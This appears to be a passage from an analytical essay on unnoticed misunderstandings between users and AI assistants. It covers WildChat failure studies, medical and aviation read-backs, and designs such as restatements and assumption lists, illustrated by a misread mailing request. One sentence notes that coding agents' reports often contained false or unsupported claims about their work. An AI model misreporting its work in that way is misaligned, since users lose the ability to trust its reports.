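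Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble later. In WildChat, users corrected or reworded something 12% of the time at the first opportunity, and 30% of the time immediately after a turn in which they had already done so. In Bing Chat, the rate rose from 8% to 32%. An assistant that has misunderstood a request may well build on its mistake, but the pattern doesn't show that one failure causes the next, because some tasks are harder than others and some users complain more readily.

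Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from a user's message whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or add something, and kept the messages for which its prediction was confident and correct. The assistants they tested almost always answered directly, even when the message called for a question. They asked an appropriate question for only about 2% of the messages that called for one, such as "I need to remove a heart," and behaved correctly on 96% of the messages that called for a direct answer.

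The test is strict about when an assistant should ask for clarification. For example, it requires a question in response to "What causes tailbone pain?", although many people would be happy with a list of common causes. The labels also reflect trouble users had with older ChatGPT models, and the models Shaikh and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, are old too.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, a sample of 2,000 WildChat requests that ChatGPT had originally answered in 2023 and 2024. They used three language models to label the old and new replies. The share labelled as going ahead without a necessary clarification fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and the share labelled as making an unstated assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. However, 27.9% of Sonnet 4.6's replies were labelled as giving more than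 the user had asked for, compared with 17.2% of the originals.

Sonnet 4.6 therefore seems to have improved, but these labels are unreliable. The labelling models' agreement was only 0.21 for missing clarifications, 0.20 for unstated assumptions and 0.10 for giving too much (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that applied the labels, so it was partly judging its own replies.

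### Failures that users don't mention

If neither the user nor the assistant starts to repair a misunderstanding, the chat log will contain an unflagged failure, meaning one the user doesn't mention. Potts and Sudhof estimated how common unflagged failures are in a random sample of 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations, after excluding hostile or explicit conversations and those the assistant immediately refused. They found a failure of some kind in 62,557 conversations.

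| How the user reacted, in Potts and Sudhof | Conversations | Share of those with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No overt sign of a problem ("invisible") | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible reaction, such as a correction or complaint | 7,632 | 12% |
| Reacted to one failure but not to another ("mixed") | 5,557 | 9% |

A developer who relied on signs such as complaints and corrections could identify up to 21% of the conversations with a failure. Potts and Sudhof say such a developer would catch only 12% of the failures, but this is slightly too pessimistic because it leaves out mixed conversations, in which the user complains about only part of what went wrong.

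The unflagged failures fell into several types, and a conversation could belong to more than one. In a "silent mismatch," the assistant addresses a different goal from the user's, but the reply is plausible enough that neither side mentions the mismatch. In a "confidence trap," the assistant confidently states something false and the user accepts it. In a "walkaway," the conversation stops with the problem unsolved. Each of these three types appeared in more conversations than visible failures did (7,632).

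The Denver exchange is a misread request, in the first section's terms, and a silent mismatch, since leaving out the office is a competent answer to a request the manager didn't make. Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, where a story can be good without being the one the user wanted. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof's explanation is that programmers can check the results and are likely to object when something is wrong.

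Language models also annotated the conversations in this part of the study. Three models labelled details of each conversation, such as whether the user corrected the assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided from a summary of these labels whether the conversation had failed and how the user had reacted. When GPT-5.4 made the same decisions from the same summaries, the two agreed 94% of the time, but any mistake in the labels would affect both. When the two models read the conversations instead of the summaries, they agreed 86% of the time.

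This method would probably miss the mistake in the Denver exchange. The model would read only "Send the usual update, but leave out Denver" and "Done", which don't show which Denver the manager meant. The more a request depends on context outside the chat, the harder it is for anyone reading the log to recognise a misunderstanding that nobody mentions. The 79% may therefore apply more to requests that spell out what the user wants than to compressed exchanges.

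### What a user's silence can mean

In 63% of the conversations that Potts and Sudhof sampled, the user sent only one message. These users had no later message in which to complain, so almost any failure in their conversations will count as invisible. In conversations with more than one user message, users did not overtly react to 50% of failures. That is a better estimate of how often people stay silent while they are still talking to the assistant, but it describes a different group of conversations, because dissatisfied people have a reason to keep writing.

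A user who doesn't mention a failure may also have noticed it and dealt with it outside the chat. Some users give up on a conversation and try again in a new one. Shaikh and colleagues found that, among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. The log of the earlier session could look the same as if the user had left without noticing the failure.

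Potts and Sudhof do not make this distinction clearly in their instructions to the annotating model. They define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or did not react to, and describe the user as leaving with a false sense of success. The log can only show whether the user reacted, so the 79% is not an estimate of the first section's 1 − h, the share of errors that users fail to recognise. To estimate that share, researchers would have to ask users soon after the conversation what they thought was wrong with the answer.

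### Replies from newer models

When people had these conversations, ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. To find out whether the results still apply, Potts and Sudhof also gave the sample of 2,000 requests to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The original replies had failed in 41.7% of cases, while the newer models failed in less than 10%. That is a large improvement even if the exact figures are uncertain, partly because Opus 4.6 was now judging its own replies and those of similarly capable models, and may have missed mistakes it would also have made.

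Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, and silent mismatches, confidence traps and walkaways were still the most common types. Potts and Sudhof take this as evidence that such failures are not just a product of old models. But all 2,000 requests came from conversations with a single user message, and the people who wrote them never saw the new replies, so they had no chance to object. Although the test can show that newer models fail less often, it doesn't measure whether users would be more or less likely to point out the remaining failures.

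If users stayed silent about the same share of failures as before, the number of unflagged failures would fall with the failure rate. But people who rarely see an assistant fail may have less reason to check its answers, as the previous section explained.

### Users who push back

Some users speak up much more than others. A later study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), examined WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully the user worked with the assistant in each conversation, on a four-step scale from minimal to high fluency. The main results cover the 20,969 conversations left after the researchers removed two large groups of near-identical requests that would have distorted the figures.

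Failures occurred in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% of the least fluent users'. The table below gives these figures per 100 conversations.

| Per 100 conversations, calculated from Potts and Sudhof | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64 | 24 |
| User reacted | 38 | 3 |
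| User didn't react | 14 | 21 |
| User reacted to one failure but not another | 12 | 1 |

The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. Together, the last two rows show that about 26 of every 100 conversations with highly fluent users contained a failure the user didn't mention, compared with about 21 for the least fluent. Fluent users evidently react to far more failures, but no smaller a share of their conversations contains one they don't mention.

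Fluent users also attempt harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. Their tasks were still more complex when Potts and Sudhof looked only at successful conversations. After accounting for complexity, conversation length and subject, they found that higher fluency was associated with more success and with failures that were easier to see, but failures were less visible in more complex tasks. A conversation counted as successful if the models found no sign of failure, so the successes may include mistakes that neither the user nor the models detected.

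Potts and Sudhof argue that fluent users do better because they refine their requests and question the answers, and that companies should design assistants to encourage this. The study doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The fluency rating depends partly on whether users refined their requests or passively accepted what they got. Since a failure becomes visible when the user objects to it, some of the link between fluency and visible failures follows from how the two are defined. People who push back may also know more about their subject, which the study didn't measure.

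The rating describes how someone behaved in one conversation, which may not be typical. The manager might spend an hour improving a difficult report with the assistant, questioning the figures and rejecting two drafts, and would probably get a high rating. When she later sends eight words about a routine mailing and accepts "Done," she would look like one of the least fluent users, even if she had learned more about working with AI since.

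## Read-backs, stated assumptions and other ways to bring errors to light

In the Denver exchange, neither side had a reason to start a repair, because the request seemed clear to both. In a read-back, the receiver repeats the message as she understood it, so the sender can correct any misunderstanding before anyone acts, even if neither of them suspects a problem. Hospitals and air traffic controllers use read-backs routinely, even between experienced professionals.

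Bansal and colleagues cite research that identifies shared mental models, closed-loop communication and mutual trust as core mechanisms of successful teamwork. People with a shared mental model understand the task in similar ways, so they can leave a lot unsaid. In closed-loop communication, the receiver confirms each message to the sender, which takes extra words. Teams can evidently benefit from both, so they have to judge when they can safely skip the confirmation.

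### When a team can leave things unsaid

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to stack cards in the right order. They can't see their own cards, and the rules strictly limit what they can tell each other, as *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) explains. A player might use one of the team's few hints to point out which of a partner's cards is red. If the team needs a red card, the partner can infer that they should play it, although the hint mentioned only its colour.

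*Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams* (Liang, Proft and colleagues, 2019) studied implicit signals between people and an AI partner. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) cites it as showing that implicit communication can be a powerful tool for mixed teams.

But a hint works only if the partner draws the intended conclusion from it. *A Cooperative Benchmark* describes AI agents that learned Hanabi through extensive training and scored over 23 out of 25 points in two-player games. When researchers paired ten of these agents with new partners, the average fell to 2 or 3 points. A simple program that gave hints at random averaged 5.1. Nobody had designed the agents to adapt to other players, so their signals did more harm than good outside the team that had developed them.

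Yang and Mavrogiannis tested a physical version of this problem. A person and a robot carried a stick past an obstacle without talking, and both had to pass on the same side. The robot estimated how uncertain its partner was about which side they were heading for, and chose its movements partly to reduce that uncertainty. In a study with 24 people, teams performed better with this robot than with versions that didn't signal, and people considered it more fluent and competent.

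The robot's partner also discovers a misunderstanding about direction almost immediately, because they feel the stick pull the other way. The manager can't detect a misunderstanding from the reply "Done."

### Read-backs in hospitals and air traffic control

Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-backs at three healthcare organisations. When laboratory staff telephoned a critical test result, they asked the recipient to repeat it. In 822 calls, this exposed 29 errors (3.5%), which the staff could then correct. The error rate was highest in calls to physicians (6 errors in 95 calls).

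The read-back took an average of 12.8 seconds, which adds up to almost three hours for all the calls, or about six minutes for each error corrected. That seems a short time to spend on preventing a doctor from acting on the wrong result. But the study counted only the errors that someone noticed. If a nurse repeated a result incorrectly and the laboratory didn't catch it, the call would have been counted as error-free. The 3.5% is therefore a minimum error rate, and the study doesn't show what share of errors read-backs catch.

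A read-back works only if the sender listens to it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a US safety goal that staff who receive orders or test results by phone should write them down, read them back and get confirmation from the person who gave them. In aviation, a controller who doesn't notice a pilot's incorrect read-back makes a "hearback error". These errors happen partly because a controller who has just given an altitude expects to hear the same one back.

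The share of errors that a read-back catches is therefore a product of two chances,

h = s × a

where s is the chance that the read-back shows the error and a is the chance that the sender notices it there. If read-backs showed 90% of errors and senders noticed 80% of those, they would catch 72%. If the read-back doesn't show the error at all, the sender can't catch it however carefully she listens.

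Repeating a message may also help the receiver remember it. In 88 simulated medical crises, staff passed on information to an anaesthetist who didn't know the patient. Anaesthetists who read back an item were about eight times as likely to know it as those who gave no verbal response, while those who answered without repeating it were about three times as likely. Attention may partly explain the difference, since an anaesthetist who is listening closely is probably more likely both to repeat an item and to remember it.

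A read-back can't reveal what nobody has mentioned. In another set of simulations, the researchers gave individual members of medical teams relevant facts about a patient, and 38% of the time nobody passed the fact on. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory also describes a patient who received two doses of the drug Zosyn before the pharmacy pointed out that it was derived from penicillin and the staff stopped it. A nurse could have read back "Zosyn" correctly without learning that it was derived from penicillin.

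A structured handover can help with such omissions because it gives staff a fixed list of topics to cover. In the interns' handovers described earlier, the departing doctors could choose what to emphasise, and their replacements often missed what mattered most. A fixed list would at least make it easier to notice that someone had skipped a topic.

Aviation also shows that communication can be short and still safe. Studies in the 1990s found that pilots made more read-back errors as controllers' messages became more complex, which led to a recommendation that controllers send shorter messages. In later recordings from five US approach-control facilities, more than half of the controllers' messages were fairly short but contained a lot of information. The share of full read-backs from pilots also rose, from 60% in 1996 to over 82% in 2004.

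These short messages are relatively safe because pilots and controllers learn standard phrases with fixed meanings, and because the read-back follows within seconds. Training can also make confirmation a habit. Ulmer (2022) observed 15 nurses in a children's intensive care unit before and after an afternoon of simulated emergencies. One and three months later, they left significantly fewer spoken messages unanswered than before the training. But the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether patients were safer.

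The manager and the assistant have none of these advantages. They have never agreed on what "the usual update" means, she doesn't get prompt feedback on mistakes, and nobody has trained her to check how the assistant understood a request.

### Restating a request so that an error shows

When a doctor mishears the laboratory's "fifteen" and repeats "fifty", the laboratory can catch the mistake. An assistant receives the exact text of the manager's message, so repeating it word for word might at most help her notice a typing error or a name that autocorrect had changed. The error in the Denver exchange is in what the words refer to, so a useful restatement has to include the assistant's interpretation.

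Suppose the assistant restates the request before sending anything. The table compares four versions.

| What the assistant writes | Shows the wrong Denver | Shows the old list |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll send the usual update and leave out Denver. OK?" | No | No |
| "I'll leave out the Denver office. OK?" | Yes | No |
| "I'll use the April list, leave out the Denver office and include the Denver client. OK?" | Yes | Yes, if she remembers that she changed it in June |
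| The same message, with "Your mail program has a newer list with one more name." | Yes | Yes |

The first version repeats the manager's shorthand, so s is zero. She will read "Denver" as the client and approve the mailing, and may then feel more confident than if the assistant hadn't asked. The second version is three words shorter, but it gives her a chance to catch the error because it replaces "Denver" with the recipient the assistant has chosen.

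An assistant could do this without recognising that "Denver" is ambiguous. It would only have to replace each context-dependent expression with the name, date or number it is about to use. Software could require this for certain actions, for example by showing the full list of addresses before sending an email.

The manager might still overlook the word "office," just as people overlook "Moses" in the question about the Ark. The third version gives her a second chance to notice the mistake, because it mentions that the client will get the update, which she wanted to prevent. For the fourth version, the assistant has to compare its stored list with the one in her mail program. Without that comparison, its restatement could describe its plan accurately and still not mention the new colleague.

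No experiment described here compares these kinds of restatement, so their advantages are inferred from the example. The telephone study supports the general idea of checking a message before acting on it, but it dealt with test results, where words and numbers usually have only one meaning.

An assistant can also expose its interpretation in other ways. The following table shows how five of them might work in the Denver exchange.

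| Method | What the manager might see | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "I'll leave out the Denver office. OK?" | A misread request | A short delay and a reply |
| Plan for approval | Steps for choosing recipients, editing the text and sending it | Wrong or missing steps | Time to read the plan before work starts |
| Clarifying question | "The Denver office or the client?" | An ambiguity the assistant has noticed | An answer from her |
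| List of assumptions and omissions | "I assumed the April list was current. I didn't check for bounced emails." | Guesses and gaps the assistant knows about | A longer reply |
| Visible, editable memory | "Recipients of the usual update, saved in April" | Wrong or outdated notes | Time to find and correct them |

### When an assistant should ask

A clarifying question takes less reading than a plan, and the answer can be a single word. But an assistant asks only when it recognises that it may have misunderstood. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which a system weighed its uncertainty about the user's goal against the costs and benefits of different actions. In a simple version of this idea, the assistant asks when

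(1 − p) × L > c

where p is its confidence in its interpretation, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong one, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. With L at 100 and c at 2, it should ask whenever p is below 98%.

If the assistant considered the office and the client equally likely, it would have to ask. But if its notes are mostly about the office and make it 99% confident, the expected loss is only 1, so it sends the mailing. The rule works as intended, but the confidence is wrong. The experiment with the route maps suggested that seeing only one side's information can make a model more likely to assume that two people agree. Persistent memory could therefore make an assistant less likely to ask questions when it most needs to ask them.

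The earlier work that Bansal and colleagues describe also explored colours that changed gradually to show how sure the system was that it had understood the user. Reading a colour takes the user less time than answering a question. In the Denver exchange, however, a confident assistant would have shown the colour for "understood," which might have reassured the manager.

The tests in the previous section show that assistants have often failed to ask questions when they should. But those tests didn't measure how many errors users caught when they were asked, so they don't show how much the questions help.

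A question also has to be worded so that the answer shows which of the possible meanings is intended. "Should I leave out Denver?" would not do this. For the same reason, "Is the April list still current?" is better than "Should I use the usual list?"

The manager may also have closed the chat before the assistant's question appears. AHRQ's *Tool: Check-Back*, guidance from a US health agency, warns that recipients may not read emails and texts promptly, which can delay a diagnosis. For a routine mailing, the assistant could limit the delay by holding only the two Denver recipients' emails until she answers and sending the update to everyone else. That would prevent the mistake with the client, although the assistant would still be using the old list.

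### Reviewing a plan

For a longer task, an assistant can write a plan and ask the user to approve it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a programming bug. The agent might misunderstand a requirement, such as compatibility with older software, or forget to update the tests. The user could catch either mistake by reading the plan before the agent changes any code, but the plan wouldn't show problems that arise only during the work, such as an unexpected error.

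Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make people think harder about such plans. In an online experiment, 214 people each reviewed five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or improving the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, the AI tool showed a plan and a draft based on it. Two of the plans had no planted error. The other three had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps, and their drafts had matching faults.

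Participants first rated how close the work was to being ready. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of four groups, which differed in what happened next:

- The "assumptions" group picked a step and identified what the AI might have assumed, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- The "what if" group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
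- A third group did both exercises.
- The control group clicked a button to continue.

All participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting faulty work as over-reliance. They also measured accuracy, which includes recognising when a plan is correct.

The assumptions group had the lowest rate of over-reliance and the what-if group the highest. This was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance between groups. The experiment therefore didn't show that identifying assumptions reduces over-reliance compared with simply clicking a button, although Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that it was the most effective exercise is easy to read that way.

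The result is harder to interpret because their statistical model, which accounts for differences between tasks and people, appears to reverse the ranking.

| Group in Ghosh and colleagues | People | Rank for accuracy in the raw data | Accuracy reported from the model | Accuracy if the model's outcome was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both exercises | 59 | 2 | 42% | 58% |
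| Control | 60 | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 50 | 4 | 58% | 42% |

Taken literally, the model's odds ratio of 0.45 means that the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions exercise were less than half those in the control group. Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe this as consistent with the raw data, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. They also write that the exercise made incorrect judgments of errors less likely.

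One possible explanation is that the model predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. The last column shows the figures for that case, and their ranking matches the raw one. This would also explain why the model seems to show that people were more accurate on tasks with planted errors, when they were less accurate on them in the raw data. If the explanation is right, the odds ratio favours the assumptions exercise, at about 2.2.

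This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and it wouldn't resolve every inconsistency. Ghosh and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002 for the odds ratio comparing the assumptions group with the control group, but 0.33 for a comparison of the same groups that corrects for multiple tests. Until they clarify the analysis, the experiment is weak evidence for or against asking users to identify assumptions.

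Participants' opinions of the exercises were also a poor guide to their effects. People who did both exercises gave them higher helpfulness ratings than people who did only one, but they didn't detect significantly more errors. Ghosh and colleagues write in their summary that users considered the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant.

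In separate interviews, 12 people thought aloud while reviewing similar work. Only four read the plan first, while five started with the draft and three used the plan mainly as a reference. The exercises made people look at steps they had skipped. One participant had felt unsure where to start, but after thinking about assumptions, they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material.

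This suggests one way to make a plan more useful for the manager. If the plan included the step "use the saved recipient list," the assistant could ask her what must be true for that step to work, and she might realise that the list must not have changed. But in the experiment, GPT-4o had written the possible assumptions in advance. An assistant that had missed the change might offer her only irrelevant assumptions, such as that everyone on the list reads English.

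The experiment also differs from approving a plan before work starts. Participants saw the draft along with the plan, and they were reviewing tasks the researchers had written. The manager would know more about her own mailing, but she might be less patient with a plan for something she considers routine. The agent may also depart from a plan after she approves it, so she can't rely on the plan to know what the agent did.

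### Reporting assumptions and omissions

An assistant can also list its own assumptions. This takes less effort for the user than finding them, but it works only if the assistant recognises what it has assumed. It can say "I assumed you meant the Denver office" only if it knows that there was another possibility. A restatement that names the recipients of a message can help the user spot a mistake even when the assistant doesn't know it has made an assumption.

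Lists may work better for gaps that an agent finds while working. Suppose the agent preparing the 14 client reports adds two fixed headings to its final message, "Estimated figures" and "Checks not done." Under the first, it writes "March sales for one client." The manager then doesn't have to think to ask whether any figures were estimated. If none were, the agent would have to write "None," which is a claim she can hold it to. Without the heading, she would have to guess whether a report that mentioned no estimates contained any.

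Fixed headings serve a similar purpose to the topics in a structured handover. They also take less effort to read than a new list of caveats each time, because the manager learns where to look. But an agent can enter incorrect information under a heading. Given how often coding agents' reports contained false or unsupported claims, software should supply the entries where it can, for example by counting the emails that bounced.

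The agent's list is also more useful when it is specific. "Some figures may be estimates" is true of almost any report and gives the manager nothing to check. If the agent writes "I used February's sales for the Denver client because March's were missing", she knows what it did and why, and can decide whether that is acceptable. She could also miss an important warning in a long list of general ones.

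### Showing what the assistant remembers

The main assistants already let users view and correct at least some stored information. If the manager opened the memory settings, she might find the spring list and update it. This would prevent the same mistake in every later mailing, whereas correcting a restatement might fix only the current one.

But she would have to look there before anything went wrong. A store can contain hundreds of entries, and the old list looks correct unless she compares it with the current one, which she has little reason to do while she thinks the assistant's work is fine. Showing the relevant entry beside the request it affects would probably help more, such as "Using your recipient list, saved in April," with a link to edit it.

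Even this would reveal only the entries the assistant used. If she had told the assistant in June about the new colleague and it failed to retrieve that note, the display would show only the April list. The date might remind her of the change, but the software could reveal the missed note directly only by searching for newer entries that conflict with the one it is about to use.

Bansal and colleagues mention a different approach, in which systems try to identify the past events that a user is likely to remember and refer to. The manager and the assistant need a record of the same occasions, and she needs to know which ones it has kept. This approach addresses that problem, while ordinary memory lists don't. If the assistant wrote "as in the mailing on 3 September, when you left out the Denver office," she would recognise the occasion and could see at once that this time was different.

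### When people approve without reading

Each of these methods gives the user more to read. If she has to approve every request, she may soon click "OK" without looking, and *a* will fall towards zero however good the restatements are. This is often called confirmation fatigue. None of the studies above measured it in people who used an assistant for weeks, but the effort of checking, described earlier, makes it likely.

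*Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* reports a survey of 92 staff at a public hospital, who generally agreed that read-backs reduce errors but rated the time required as the strongest barrier to using them, ahead of training or a lack of safety culture. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the methods that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

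The manager could therefore catch more of the important errors if the assistant asked for fewer confirmations. Suppose she sends 1,000 requests, the assistant misreads 20 of them, and she catches 90% of the errors in the confirmations she reads. Ten of the misread requests are among the 100 whose results are hard to undo, such as emails to clients. The other numbers in the table are also hypothetical.

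| | Confirm every request | Confirm only the 100 that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of confirmations she reads | 30% | 90% |
| Hard-to-undo errors caught, out of 10 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Other errors caught, out of 10 | 2.7 | 0 |
| All errors caught, out of 20 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

With a tenth of the confirmations, she catches three times as many of the errors that are hard to undo. This result depends on her reading rare confirmations more carefully. If she read 30% in both cases, the second policy would catch only 2.7 errors in total, all of them hard to undo.

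The assistant would also have to choose which requests to confirm. A rule that skips confirmation for requests that have gone well before would skip it for "Send the usual update." A rule based on consequences would require confirmation, because the email goes to people outside the company and the manager can't take it back. That rule could also require confirmation whenever something has changed since last time, such as the recipients.

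For less serious actions, the assistant could restate its interpretation without waiting for approval. If the mail program can delay sending, the assistant might write, "Sending in ten minutes to the April list, without the Denver office," and let her cancel. She wouldn't have to click anything if the interpretation was right. But if it was wrong and she didn't read the notice in time, the update would go to the Denver client, as it did before.
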